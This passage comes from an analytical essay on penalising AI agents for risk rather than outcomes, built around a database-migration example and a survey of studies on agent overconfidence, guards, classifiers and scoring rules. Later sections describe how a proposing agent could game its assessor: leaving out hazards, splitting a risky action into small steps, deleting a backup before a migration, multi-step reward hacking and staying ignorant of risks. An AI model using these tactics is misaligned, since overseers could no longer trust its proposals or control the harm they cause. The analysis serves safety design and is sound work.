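| 3 | £0.90 | £9.00 |

The better lottery has the same three prizes as the worse one plus 80p each, but they fall on different draws. The better lottery pays £10.50 on average and the worse one £9.70, yet the worse one pays more on two draws out of three. A principal who judged only the choice would reward agents for picking the better lottery. A principal with complete outcome bias would reward them whenever their lottery paid more than the other. With a £10 bonus, this second principal would pay an agent £3.33 on average for choosing the better lottery and £6.67 for choosing the worse one.

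The principals in the experiment knew which lottery the agent had chosen. They still tended to give the bonus when that lottery had paid more than the other, so agents did better by choosing the worse lottery. Most agents expected this, but only the strategically sophisticated ones tended to act on it. In Loewenfeld's statistical model of the principals' decisions, each principal appeared to be either completely biased by the outcome or completely unbiased, and the less cognitively sophisticated principals showed more bias.

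Loewenfeld describes the agents' behaviour as an apparent failure of strategic reasoning, and suggests that outcome bias may matter most with sophisticated agents such as chief executives and fund managers. A proposer in training would not need to reason strategically, because training favours whichever choice has earned more bonuses. It could learn the wrong lesson from a biased evaluator much faster than the right one from actual losses. With a completely biased principal, about 16 tries of each lottery would give a difference of two standard errors, compared with about 890 migrations of each kind under a correct outcome penalty.

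In the online follow-up, some agents choose 15 times between the same two lotteries and learn after each choice whether they got the bonus. This could show whether experience leads ordinary people to choose the worse lottery. The registry entry, *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3*, gives a target of 880 participants and marks the trial as completed, but lists no results.

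A manager would make the same mistake with migrations if she rewarded the agent whenever its plan turned out better than the other. She would favour the fast plan because the size of the rare loss would not count. GRPO also favours the fast plan when it compares one plan of each kind.

### Agents with little left to lose

As shown earlier, a cap on the outcome penalty makes the fast plan more attractive in a single choice. When an agent makes a series of choices that one big loss can end, its attitude to risk also depends on how many choices remain. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) analyses this case.

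In their model, the agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and it must stop when the budget reaches zero. If the budget is *b*, a reward of *R* counts as the larger of *R* and −*b*, because the agent can't lose more than it has. An action's value is the average of this limited reward plus what the agent can expect to earn afterwards if it survives. The limit on losses encourages the agent to gamble, but it also has reason to be cautious, because running out of budget would end its future earnings.

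Their example is an assistant that can answer a user in three ways.

| Action | Possible rewards | True average | Average with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give a very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but an assistant with a budget of 10 and one round left gives the very detailed one, because it has only 10 to lose even if the penalty is 100. With a small budget and many rounds left, it asks for more detail to avoid running out of budget. With a large enough budget, it gives the moderate answer. The assistant is instructed to maximise total reward in every case, so a designer who looked only at its instructions would not expect these differences.

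The same thing can happen with migrations. Suppose a failed migration scores −100, the operator then retires the agent, and past earnings don't change how much it can lose. For the last migration, the fast plan averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 and the slow plan averages about 5.9. The fast plan averages about 3 more but adds 0.9 percentage points to the risk of losing all future earnings, so the slow plan is better only if the agent expects to earn more than about 334 afterwards. An agent that knew how many migrations it had left would use the slow plan at first and switch to the fast one for its last 47.

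Raising the penalty for the worst result does not help once it exceeds the agent's budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to raise the reward for actions that can never lead to that result, which is impossible if every action might. But they assume that the designer can adjust rewards only according to the result and the budget, not the action. A risk penalty doesn't have this restriction, because it is a small deduction for the fast plan itself.

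They also gave five language models a simple game. Each model started with $1 and could pick a silver coin that always paid $1 or a golden coin that was equally likely to win or lose $10. The game ended if the money ran out. The three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, chose the golden coin when they had three rounds to play and were told to think for as long as necessary. They chose silver when they had ten rounds or were told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning always chose silver.

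This fits the theory, but the researchers present it only as an illustration, and the models are more than a year old. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written answers suggest that it may have been right about the ten-round game by accident. It counted the full $10 loss there, but in the three-round game it had limited the loss to the money available. Since the models knew the odds and were told to maximise returns, the experiment tested reasoning from a description, not an attitude learned from penalties.

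### A habit of acting first

In experiments on more realistic tasks, language-model agents often act when they should check or stop. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent. In one task, a user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to delete files to free as much space as possible, and the agent has to work out that it should keep the important ones. All 19 models typically acted at the first opportunity instead of looking for more information, which Plaut calls a "bias for action".

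Plaut tested whether further training could change this habit, but not where it came from. Training that rewarded finished tasks and rarely penalised harm might produce such a habit. The evaluator gave each run a safety score from 0 to 3, based on how likely and how severe the possible harm was. This resembles a risk penalty, since "likely mild" and "possible severe" risks both score 1. But the score does not multiply probability by harm, and a likely severe risk scores 0 however great the harm.

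Plaut trained four models on pairs of runs to make the higher-scoring run in each pair more probable. Training on safety scores made the models much safer. When he then trained them on helpfulness scores, they kept 84 per cent of the safety gain, measured against models trained only on helpfulness. An attitude to risk learned from a penalty on conduct may therefore last when later training rewards something else.

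Across all the kinds of training, safer models were less helpful, in a nearly linear relationship (R² = 0.77). Even training on the safety and helpfulness scores together only moved the models along that line, although the training data contained runs that did well on both, in which the agent looked up the relevant information and then gave the user clear options. The training seems to have changed the models' general willingness to act more than their judgement about when to act.

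#### Letting agents stop

An agent can also be too bold because it doesn't treat doing nothing as an option. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on the same benchmark without training them. Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them that they must quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information raised it by 0.40.

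The models behind this average differed widely. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5's rose from 1.78 to 2.11, although it quit only 12 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the stricter instructions, and its score fell slightly. When no good plan is available, a risk penalty can prevent a bad proposal only if the agent will propose nothing instead, and some of these models apparently would not.

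The stricter instructions lowered helpfulness by only 0.03 on average, which seems to conflict with the trade-off that Plaut found. Different measures of helpfulness may explain some of the gap. Plaut noticed that ToolEmu's original helpfulness score partly measured whether the agent had completed the task safely, so he removed the references to safety. Bonagiri and colleagues appear to have used the original version, which would understate how much quitting reduces helpfulness. Even so, GPT-4o's helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85.

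#### More detailed rewards for conduct

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a checklist written for each task. The checklist covered the agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gave them, its final answer and its helpfulness. For most items, a program ran a simple check, such as whether the agent had called a required tool. The reward was a weighted average of the results.

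They compared this with two simpler rewards. In one, a set of rules rewarded the agent for refusing harmful requests and for using tools on harmless ones. In the other, a safety model judged each run good or bad. The table gives the average risk score over four safety benchmarks, where lower is better.

| Model | Before training | Rules | Safety model | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 15.9 |
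| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 24.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 | Training failed | Training failed | 28.2 |

The two failed runs produced models that could no longer use tools properly. The checklist did much better than the simpler rewards on the smaller Qwen model but only slightly better on the larger one. Loye and colleagues suggest that coarse rewards may teach agents to refuse too readily, but their results show little sign of this on the Qwen models. On a test of ordinary tool use, the smaller model scored 80.8 after training with the rules and 79.5 with the checklist.

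In one of their examples, which resembles the accidents described at the start, a user asked for "unnecessary files" to be cleared. Most of the other trained agents deleted files, but the agent trained with the checklist identified the risk and asked for confirmation. All three rewards depend on what the agent did, whether or not real harm followed. The comparison therefore suggests that a detailed assessment of conduct can work better than a crude one, but it doesn't show that either works better than an outcome penalty.

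### Learning the assessor's attitude

Under a risk penalty, the proposer's willingness to propose risky actions depends on the assessor's risk estimates. If the assessor misjudges every risk by the same factor, the two plans score as follows.

| Assessor's estimate | Fast plan | Slow plan | What the proposer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times too high | −90 | −4 | Propose nothing |
| Twice too high | −30 | +2 | Propose the slow plan |
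| Correct | −10 | +4 | Propose the slow plan |
| Half the true risk | 0 | +5 | Propose the slow plan |
| A tenth of the true risk | +8 | +5.8 | Propose the fast plan |

The proposer makes the right choice as long as the assessor's estimates are between two-ninths and three times the true risk. This margin is fairly wide, but it is narrower when the fast plan is the only one available. The proposer should then propose nothing, but it will propose the fast plan if the assessor puts the risk at less than half its true value.

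Errors that affect the plans differently can be worse. Suppose a cautious assessor never gives a risk below 1 per cent. Both plans then have a penalty of 20, so the fast plan scores −10 and the slow one −14. The agent proposes nothing if it is allowed to, but if it has to propose something, the assessor's caution makes it more reckless by teaching it to choose the fast plan.

The proposer can't tell from the penalty whether the assessor thinks a harm is likely or thinks it is very bad. Overestimating the probability fivefold gives the same penalty as estimating it correctly and setting the harm at 10,000 instead of 2,000. The investment agent described earlier, which learned from a cautious user to make only safe bets, had the same difficulty. A company that thinks losing customers' data is worse than the financial cost suggests can deliberately raise the harm figure to get a more cautious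 agent without waiting for failures.

If the risk estimates are wrong, however, the agent learns the wrong attitude to risk just as consistently. With estimates at a tenth of the true risk, the fast plan scores +8 in every run, including the runs that destroy the database. Over 1,000 fast migrations, the company would gain 10,000 from the work and expect to lose 20,000 from failures. The agent's rewards would not change, so someone has to notice the failures and correct the assessor.

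Overestimates are even harder to notice. An agent that has learned to propose nothing causes no failures, which may look like proof that the penalty works. It also produces no results that could show the estimates are too high, so the company has its own version of the hot stove problem. To find the mistake, the company would have to carry out some plans the assessor considers too risky, or look at results from elsewhere.

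Under an outcome penalty, agents trained separately will differ, because some see an early failure and others don't. Agents trained with the same assessor will tend to share its errors. Plaut reduced this problem by training each model on one evaluator's scores and testing it with another's, and the safety gains carried over. But both evaluators used the same scale and the same list of risks for each task, so both could have missed a risk that wasn't on the list.

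No published experiment appears to have trained language models to propose plans under each penalty and compared the attitudes to risk they learned. A fair test would use tasks with known failure rates and make the two penalties equal on average. It would then give the agents new tasks with different stakes, including some with no plan worth proposing, and record which plans they proposed. It would also need many separate training runs for each penalty, because under the outcome penalty one run might include an early failure and another might include none at all.

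## Who can estimate the risk when an action is proposed, and how well?

An assessor can do serious damage by misjudging only one plan. Suppose it penalises the slow plan correctly, giving it a score of +4, but underestimates the risk of the fast plan. The fast plan scores 10 minus 2,000 times the estimated risk, so it scores higher than the slow plan whenever the estimate is below 0.3 per cent, although the true risk is 1 per cent. More migrations don't correct this, because averaging removes only random errors, and a language model with fixed weights probably misjudges similar proposals in similar ways.

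An assessor also has to tell a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. Both plans nearly always work, so an assessor that only labels proposals "safe" or "dangerous" will probably pass both. Few published assessors for AI agents have been tested on whether they can tell such small risks apart.

### The proposer's own estimate

The agent proposing an action has read the files and written the plan, so it may have more relevant information than anyone else, and asking it for a probability takes almost no extra work. Researchers test such estimates by comparing them with what happens. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another estimated the chance that it worked.

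After reading the finished code, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a success rate of 73 per cent on average, but the true rate was 35 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77 per cent against a true 22, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61 against 27. Estimates made before the work began are more relevant to a risk penalty, and Gemini's averaged 99 per cent. These advance estimates also did little to separate easy tasks from hard ones. When a task that succeeded was compared with one that failed, GPT's estimate was higher for the success 62 per cent of the time, Claude's 64 per cent and Gemini's 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

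These were ordinary failures at hard tasks, so the errors may differ in size for rare disasters. The direction of the errors matters more, because an agent that overestimates its chance of success will tend to underestimate its risk.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, examined how models act on such estimates. They offered each model nine contracts in turn. Each contract paid $1 for working code and cost $1 for a failure, and the model could solve about half the tasks. All the models were overconfident, even after seeing their own failures, but their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and earned more, mainly because they became more cautious overall. They got only slightly better at recognising which tasks they could do. If proposers of risky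 plans behave the same way, better estimates could improve their choices even if their method of deciding stays the same.

An agent can also know that a kind of action is dangerous and still take it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the ToolEmu tasks described earlier to collect 328 simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky. They gave models released between 2023 and early 2025 three tests based on these runs.

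1. They described the situation and the action in general terms, such as deleting files from a full disk without checking their importance, and asked whether it was risky. The models said yes more than 98 per cent of the time.
2. They showed the models the detailed record of the run and asked the same question. The models said yes 78.2 per cent of the time on average.
3. They put the models into the run just before the risky step and let them continue. The models acted safely 13.3 per cent of the time on average.

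Tang and colleagues chose the runs for their danger and counted only a perfect safety score as a pass, so the last figure is not an everyday success rate. The first two tests could overstate a model's ability, because every case was risky and a model that called everything risky would have passed both. Still, the drop between the second and third tests is very large, and it was no smaller in the more capable models tested.

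### A separate model as reviewer

A model that takes a risky step can often identify the risk when it reviews that step, which suggests a remedy. Tang and colleagues added a verifier built on the same base model as the agent. It reads the proposed action along with a summary in general terms, and returns objections until the action passes or the agent runs out of attempts. Across eight models, the average share of safe continuations rose from 14 to 69 per cent. Safety instructions alone achieved part of this gain. DeepSeek-R1 went from 15.6 to 69.2 per cent with the instructions and to 78.1 with the verifier, while GPT-4o-mini went from 8.5 to 26.8 and then 71.6.

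Estimates also depend on what the reviewer is asked. Kaddour and colleagues asked some reviewers to look for bugs and others to judge whether the code was correct. Asking for bugs reduced the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. GPT lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad code, so it became no better at telling which code would fail. A statistical correction that fits a curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies reduced GPT's gap to 1 point without any new review.

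Adding reviewers from different companies may help less than hoped. When the three models forecast in advance whether the code would work, they agreed on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared forecasts were right. After the bug-finding reviews, they agreed on 44 per cent of the tasks and were right on 38 per cent of those.

Separate reviewers are already in everyday use. Claude Code, the agent in Grigorev's accident, has an "auto mode" in which model-based classifiers handle approvals instead of the user. Anthropic's engineering post on the reasons for this mode lists incidents from the company's own log, including attempted migrations against a production database. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier checks each tool call by default on most individual and team plans. It decides whether to allow a call but does not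 give a probability of failure.

The blog gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's test results for a two-stage system. The full system blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of such actions but blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls, so adding the second stage interrupts people less often but misses more of these actions.

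An outside stress test, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gave a much worse result. The testers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier missed 81.0 per cent of the forbidden actions, so it blocked only 19.0 per cent of them, about the same as the 19.8 per cent of permitted actions it blocked. A block therefore didn't help the user tell whether an action was forbidden.

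The difference matters for a risk penalty. Suppose 1 call in 100 would do serious harm. Out of 10,000 calls, Anthropic's figures imply that the classifier would allow 17 harmful ones and about 9,860 harmless ones, so an allowed call would carry a risk of 0.17 per cent. With the stress test's figures, the risk would be 1.0 per cent, the same as before the check. The 0.3 per cent threshold lies between the two, so the company would have to know which test its own proposals resemble to tell whether an allowed call falls below it.

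### A predictor trained on past failures

A company with enough records can train a model to recognise proposals that resemble past failures, as DeepMind did with its simulated humanoid. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a predictor for a difficult case, in which a malicious tool works normally at first and does harm only when the agent's final command has certain settings.

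Before the final command, the agent tries the tool three times. The system counts warnings, mismatched results and other signs of trouble. A small language model trained on labelled examples then uses these counts and the proposed command's settings to classify the command as high or low risk. On new examples from the same collection, the best version accepted 4.2 per cent of the harmful commands and rejected 5.0 per cent of the safe ones.

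Yan and colleagues combine the two error rates into one score by subtracting twice the first percentage and one and a half times the second from 100. The best version scored 84.2 on average, though its score varied widely between parts of the data. Under new conditions the score fell to 56.9, about what it would be if both error rates were 12 per cent. A migration agent's assessor would meet new conditions whenever the agent got a new tool or the company changed its database software.

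### A simulated environment

An assessor can also try to work out what an action would do, sometimes without AI. For example, Terraform's preview option would have listed everything that Grigorev's agent was about to delete. When no such preview exists, a trained model of the environment, usually called a world model, can predict the consequences.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks each action before it runs. It takes in the user's task, the history so far and the proposed action. A small neural network keeps a running summary of the history, predicts how the action would change it, and derives two scores from the prediction. One is for immediate hazards, such as deleting files. The other is for danger that builds up over several harmless-looking steps, as when an agent finds a confidential file, copies it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. The system then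 passes, holds or blocks the action. The check takes about 25 milliseconds, while one guard that reasons in words took 250 times as long, so it would be fast enough to run on every proposal.

Lin and colleagues trained the system and set its thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, then tested it on that benchmark and three others.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs in which it intervened | Safe runs in which it intervened |
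|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The false-alarm rates for all the guards on SafetyDrift are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test had about 27 safe runs and that a rate of 3.7 per cent is one false alarm. The other rows are probably a better guide to how the system would perform in a new setting. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, the system had the best balance of safety and usefulness of the guards compared.

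Its scores are not probabilities of failure, though. For the danger that builds up, the training target is 1 at the hazardous step and shrinks at a preset rate with each step before it. A score of 0.01 therefore doesn't mean that 1 such action in 100 ends badly, and the company can't multiply it by the harm to get a penalty without first matching the scores to observed failure rates.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges each proposed step by the worst results it might have. The system generates several possible results and uses a set of rules and a language model to score how bad each would be. It averages the worst scores, giving more weight to the most severe, and compares this average with what remains of a safety budget for the whole task. If the step would exceed the budget, the agent has to choose another, and after several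 failed attempts the task ends.

In tests against attackers who plant instructions for the agent, the system reduced the share of successful attacks, averaged over four models, from 76.9 to 45.2 per cent when the instructions were in the user's request, and from 48.6 to 29.7 per cent when they were in material the agent read. Using an ordinary average of the costs lost most of the benefit. For GPT-5.2, attacks placed in the user's request succeeded 48.4 per cent of the time with the full system and 77.8 per cent with the ordinary average.

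A measure of the worst results works better as a limit on what an agent may do than as a penalty. In the migration example, the average harm in the worst 5 per cent of runs is 400 for the fast plan and 40 for the slow one. If the penalties equalled those amounts, even the slow plan would score −34, and the agent would propose nothing. Simulating possible results can also miss rare failures. Even with a perfect simulation, 20 runs of the fast migration would have only an 18 per cent chance of including a failure, and the company would need about 300 runs to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

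### Deferring when the evidence is weak

An assessor that doesn't know how risky an action is may do better to say so and pass the decision to a person. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (ICML 2026), Wang, Xie and colleagues propose a rule for when to do this. They tested it on multiple-choice questions that three language models debate for up to four rounds.

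1. After each round, the system records the average probability the models give to the leading answer and its lead over the next one.
2. It finds the 128, 256 or 512 past questions with the most similar figures, and works out how often the leading answer to those was right.
3. It subtracts one allowance for differences between those questions and the present one, and another for chance.
4. If the result is above a set level, the system gives the answer. If it never reaches that level, a person decides.

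The user chooses in advance what percentage of questions the system may answer wrongly. Wang and colleagues subtract 3 percentage points from this limit for the chance that the calculation is misleading, and 2 more for the information lost by reducing a debate to two figures. The remainder is the risk the system may take when it answers, so a limit of 5 per cent or less would allow it no risk.

On the four benchmarks with enough data, the budgets ranged from 22 to 38 per cent. The system answered 28 to 84 per cent of the questions, and its wrong answers made up 2.3 to 4.4 per cent of all questions. Simple confidence thresholds did about as well once the researchers had tuned them to answer equally often. Unlike those thresholds, the method lets the user choose an acceptable error rate first and get a rule from it, provided the assumptions behind the two allowances hold.

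It would need far more data to certify a migration. A perfect record on 512 past questions would show only that reliability is at least about 92 per cent, because the allowance for chance is 7.6 percentage points. Showing that a plan fails less than 0.3 per cent of the time would take about 333,000 similar cases without a failure under the same formula. With a formula designed for rare events, it would take about 2,000, which is still a lot for most companies.

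### Rewarding honest probabilities

If a company trains its assessor, or pays it by results, the reward should be highest on average when the assessor reports its true estimate. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many natural choices don't have it. Suppose the company penalises the distance between the estimate and the result, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. For a plan with a 1 per cent risk, an honest assessor has an average penalty of 0.0198, while one that always says zero has an average of 0.01, so the assessor would learn to say zero.

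The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better, and under both rules forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The table compares an honest report with one that is ten times too low.

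| Reported risk | Brier, success | Brier, failure | Logarithmic, success | Logarithmic, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (true) | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The understatement worsens the Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00008 on average, and the logarithmic score by 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014. Under both rules, the assessor that understates the risk still gets the better score in 99 runs out of 100. An outcome penalty has the same problem with the fast plan.

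The logarithmic score appears about 170 times as sensitive, but it also varies much more from run to run. The company would need about 1,950 results with the Brier score, or about 1,070 with the logarithmic score, for the average difference between the two reports to reach two standard errors. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to an assessor that reports zero risk and is wrong. If the trainer caps the penalty to avoid this, the assessor again has an incentive to report very low risks.

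#### When the assessor gains from approval

A scoring rule ensures honesty only if the assessor gains nothing else from its report. A proposer that estimates its own risk benefits from reporting a low figure, which reduces its penalty and makes approval more likely. If the penalty is 2,000 times the reported probability, reporting 0.1 per cent when the true risk is 1 per cent cuts the penalty on each proposal from 20 to 2.

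The company could add a scoring rule to offset this, but it would have to multiply the Brier score by about 222,000, or the logarithmic score by about 1,280, to make that lie unprofitable. If the action failed after the false report, the proposer would then lose about 222,000 under the Brier score or 8,800 under the logarithmic score. The company would again be relying on very large, rare penalties, which a risk penalty was supposed to avoid.

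The proposer would still gain from smaller lies. Saying 0.9 per cent saves it 2, while the expected loss is only 0.22 with the enlarged Brier score and 0.07 with the enlarged logarithmic one. So it is better to leave the estimate to an assessor that gets the same reward whether or not the plan goes ahead. The proposer can still supply its own estimate, as long as its penalty doesn't depend on it.

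### Checking the estimates when failures are rare

The company can learn almost nothing from one migration about whether the risk was 0.3 or 1 per cent, so it has to pool many proposals. Suppose the assessor has estimated a 0.3 per cent risk of failure for each of 1,300 fast plans. If that estimate is right, about four will fail, and if the true risk is 1 per cent, about 13 will. The company could conclude that the estimates are too low if eight or more plans fail. It would then have about a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, whichever of the two risks is the true one.

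The company can pool proposals with different estimates by adding up the estimated probabilities to get the number of failures it should expect. A thousand plans at 0.1 per cent and 200 at 1 per cent should produce about three failures in total. Ten databases lost in one cloud outage are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, because the failures have a common cause.

If no run fails, a rule of thumb gives 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 3 divided by the number of runs. Supporting an estimate of 0.3 per cent therefore takes about 1,000 runs without a failure, and supporting the slow plan's 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

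An assessor can pass such a check and still be of little use. In the earlier example, 1 database in 50 has hidden links to live systems, and the fast plan fails on half of those and on no others. An assessor that gives every fast plan a risk of 1 per cent is right on average, but the risk for linked databases is 50 per cent. Checking the estimates for linked and unlinked databases separately would expose the error. Correcting it would be valuable because the agent could then use the fast plan on the 49 databases in 50 where it is safe.

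The pool also leaves out proposals that the approver refused, but the company can run some of these on copies of the database to see whether the assessor overestimated their risk.

### Hazards that nobody has thought of

An assessor can estimate only the dangers that its training, rules or simulation cover. Grigorev didn't know that deleting his database would also delete the backups, and a reviewer without that knowledge would have made the same mistake. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can share weaknesses. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence, such as simulations, records from real use and deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

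A company can use its record of past failures to estimate roughly how often new kinds of failure will occur. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the share of past observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If a company has recorded 40 failures and 10 of them were one-off kinds, the chance that its next failure will be of a new kind is about one in four. The method assumes that conditions stay the same, so the estimate will be too low just after the agents get a new tool.

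For an unfamiliar action, the company can base the charge on the highest risk consistent with its evidence. After 100 runs without a failure, the rule of thumb puts the risk below 3 per cent, so a cautious charge would be 60. The company should use this method only for new actions, because a high minimum charge for every plan would remove the slow plan's advantage. A high charge would also discourage agents from trying anything new, so the company may have to pay for the trials itself. Reid and colleagues suggest testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. A new migration tool might start on a simulated database, move to a copy of a real one, and then handle one small customer.

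The company can also limit the harm from a failure, even if nobody can predict the cause. Suppose it keeps a backup that the agent has no permission to delete, so that a failed migration costs 100 instead of 2,000. A hidden hazard that adds one percentage point to the risk then costs 1 on average instead of 20. The assessor's accuracy also matters less, because the fast plan would now be the better choice even if it failed 4 times in 100.

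## How can a proposer lower its penalty without lowering the risk?

A risk penalty depends on the assessor's estimate of a plan's risk, and an outcome penalty depends on which failures the company notices and attributes to the proposer. Neither depends directly on the true risk, so a proposer can reduce its penalty by changing what the company sees, without making the migration any safer.

If one way of describing a plan gets lower risk estimates, training will make the agent use it more often, even if the agent doesn't intend to lower its penalty.

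### Looking safe

As shown earlier, the proposer does best by proposing the fast plan if the assessor believes it is as safe as the slow one. The proposer can create that belief without lying, by leaving out a hazard or dwelling on the precautions. An assessor who reads only the proposal can't tell that a hazard was left out.

A proposer might also divide a risky action into steps whose individual risks are too small to be penalised. Suppose the assessor ignores any risk below 1 in 500. Ten steps that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the full harm would then receive no penalty. If the assessor judged every step correctly, it would give each a penalty of 2, for a total of 20, the same as the penalty for the fast plan as a whole.

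An agent can also lower its penalty by splitting a plan into separate proposals when the danger comes from a combination of steps. Suppose the company has a backup that reduces the harm of a failed migration from 2,000 to 100. The agent first proposes deleting the backup to save space, which looks harmless while the database is working. It then proposes the fast plan. If the assessor judges each proposal as though the other didn't exist, the penalties are about 0 and 1, although the expected harm of carrying out both is 20.

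The assessor can prevent this by penalising each proposal for the expected harm it adds, given everything already approved. With the backup gone, the migration gets a penalty of 20. If the agent proposes the migration first, the migration gets a penalty of 1, and deleting the backup before the migration runs gets a penalty of 19. The total is the same in either order, but the assessor has to keep track of earlier proposals and understand how they interact.

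Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study a related problem in training, which they call multi-step reward hacking. An agent does this when it gets a high total reward from an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. They expect such strategies to be harder to detect than single bad actions, partly because an early step can make evaluations of later steps unreliable.

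### Staying ignorant

An agent can also keep its penalty low by not looking for hazards. Whether this works depends on how the company penalises risks the agent never noticed.

As before, 1 database in 50 has hidden links to live systems, and the fast plan fails on half of those and on no others. Suppose the slow plan fails 1 time in 1,000 with or without links, and the agent can run a check that shows whether a database has links but lowers its score by 1. An agent that runs the check can use the fast plan on the 98 per cent of databases without links and the slow plan on the rest. Its average score is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 4 − 1 = 8.88.

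| What the penalty depends on | Fast plan, no check | Slow plan, no check | Check, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk the agent did foresee | +10 | +4 | +8.88 |
| The risk it could have foreseen | −10 | +4 | +8.88 |
| The outcome | −10 | +4 | +8.88 |

The first row assumes an agent that hasn't checked for links foresees no failure of the fast plan, so it receives no penalty. Checking can then only lower its score. Even if the check itself deducted no points, the agent would average 9.88 by checking and 10 by not checking.

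In the second row, the agent no longer gains by not knowing whether the database is linked. An assessor who runs the check gives a fast migration a penalty of 0 if the database is unlinked and 1,000 if it is linked, which averages 20. An assessor who can't run the check can give every fast migration of an unchecked database a penalty of 20. This requires only an estimate of how often the check would find a link, and it gives a risk-neutral agent the same incentive.

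The example also suggests a limit on the agent's duty to check. Checking raises the company's average gain from 4 to 9.88 before the cost of the check, so it is worth doing if it costs less than 5.88. Under both the second and third rows, the agent has reason to make that choice, so nobody has to write a rule about which checks are reasonable.

#### What the law-and-economics models find

The third row illustrates a result from research on accident law. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises two earlier analyses, Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) and one by Louis Kaplow and Shavell from the same year. In both models, people are risk-neutral and have no insurance, and strict liability, which makes them pay for any harm they cause, leads them to acquire the right amount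 of information and take the right amount of care.

Negligence rules are less predictable. Kaplow and Shavell argued that these rules make people too keen to acquire information, because those who meet the standard of care escape liability. Suppose the fast plan is the only one available, and it also fails 1 time in 1,000 on unlinked databases. A check would let the company gain 8 on 98 per cent of databases, so it is worth 7.84 to the company. Under a fault-based penalty, the agent would not be penalised for the remaining risk and would keep the full 10, so it would spend up to 9.80 on the check.

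The error can also go the other way. If the slow plan is available and the fast plan is safe on unlinked databases, as in the table, an agent under the fault-based penalty scores 6 by proposing the slow plan without checking. Checking raises its score to 9.92, so the agent would spend at most 3.92 on a check worth 5.88 to the company. This fits Shavell's conclusion, after comparing several negligence rules, that the result depends on the details of the rule.

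Bajtelsmit and Thistle extend the analysis to risk-averse people who can buy insurance, and find that such people may prefer to stay ignorant even when the information is free. Someone who learns that an activity is dangerous can take better precautions, but also learns that it will cost more than expected. To a risk-averse person, finding out is therefore a gamble, which they can avoid by buying insurance without finding out.

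A flat penalty of 20 for unchecked databases works like insurance. If an agent must use the fast plan whatever it finds, its penalty is always 20 without checking, and either 0 or 1,000 after checking. Both options average 20, so a risk-averse agent would rather not check. An agent that can switch to the slow plan after bad news has much more reason to check.

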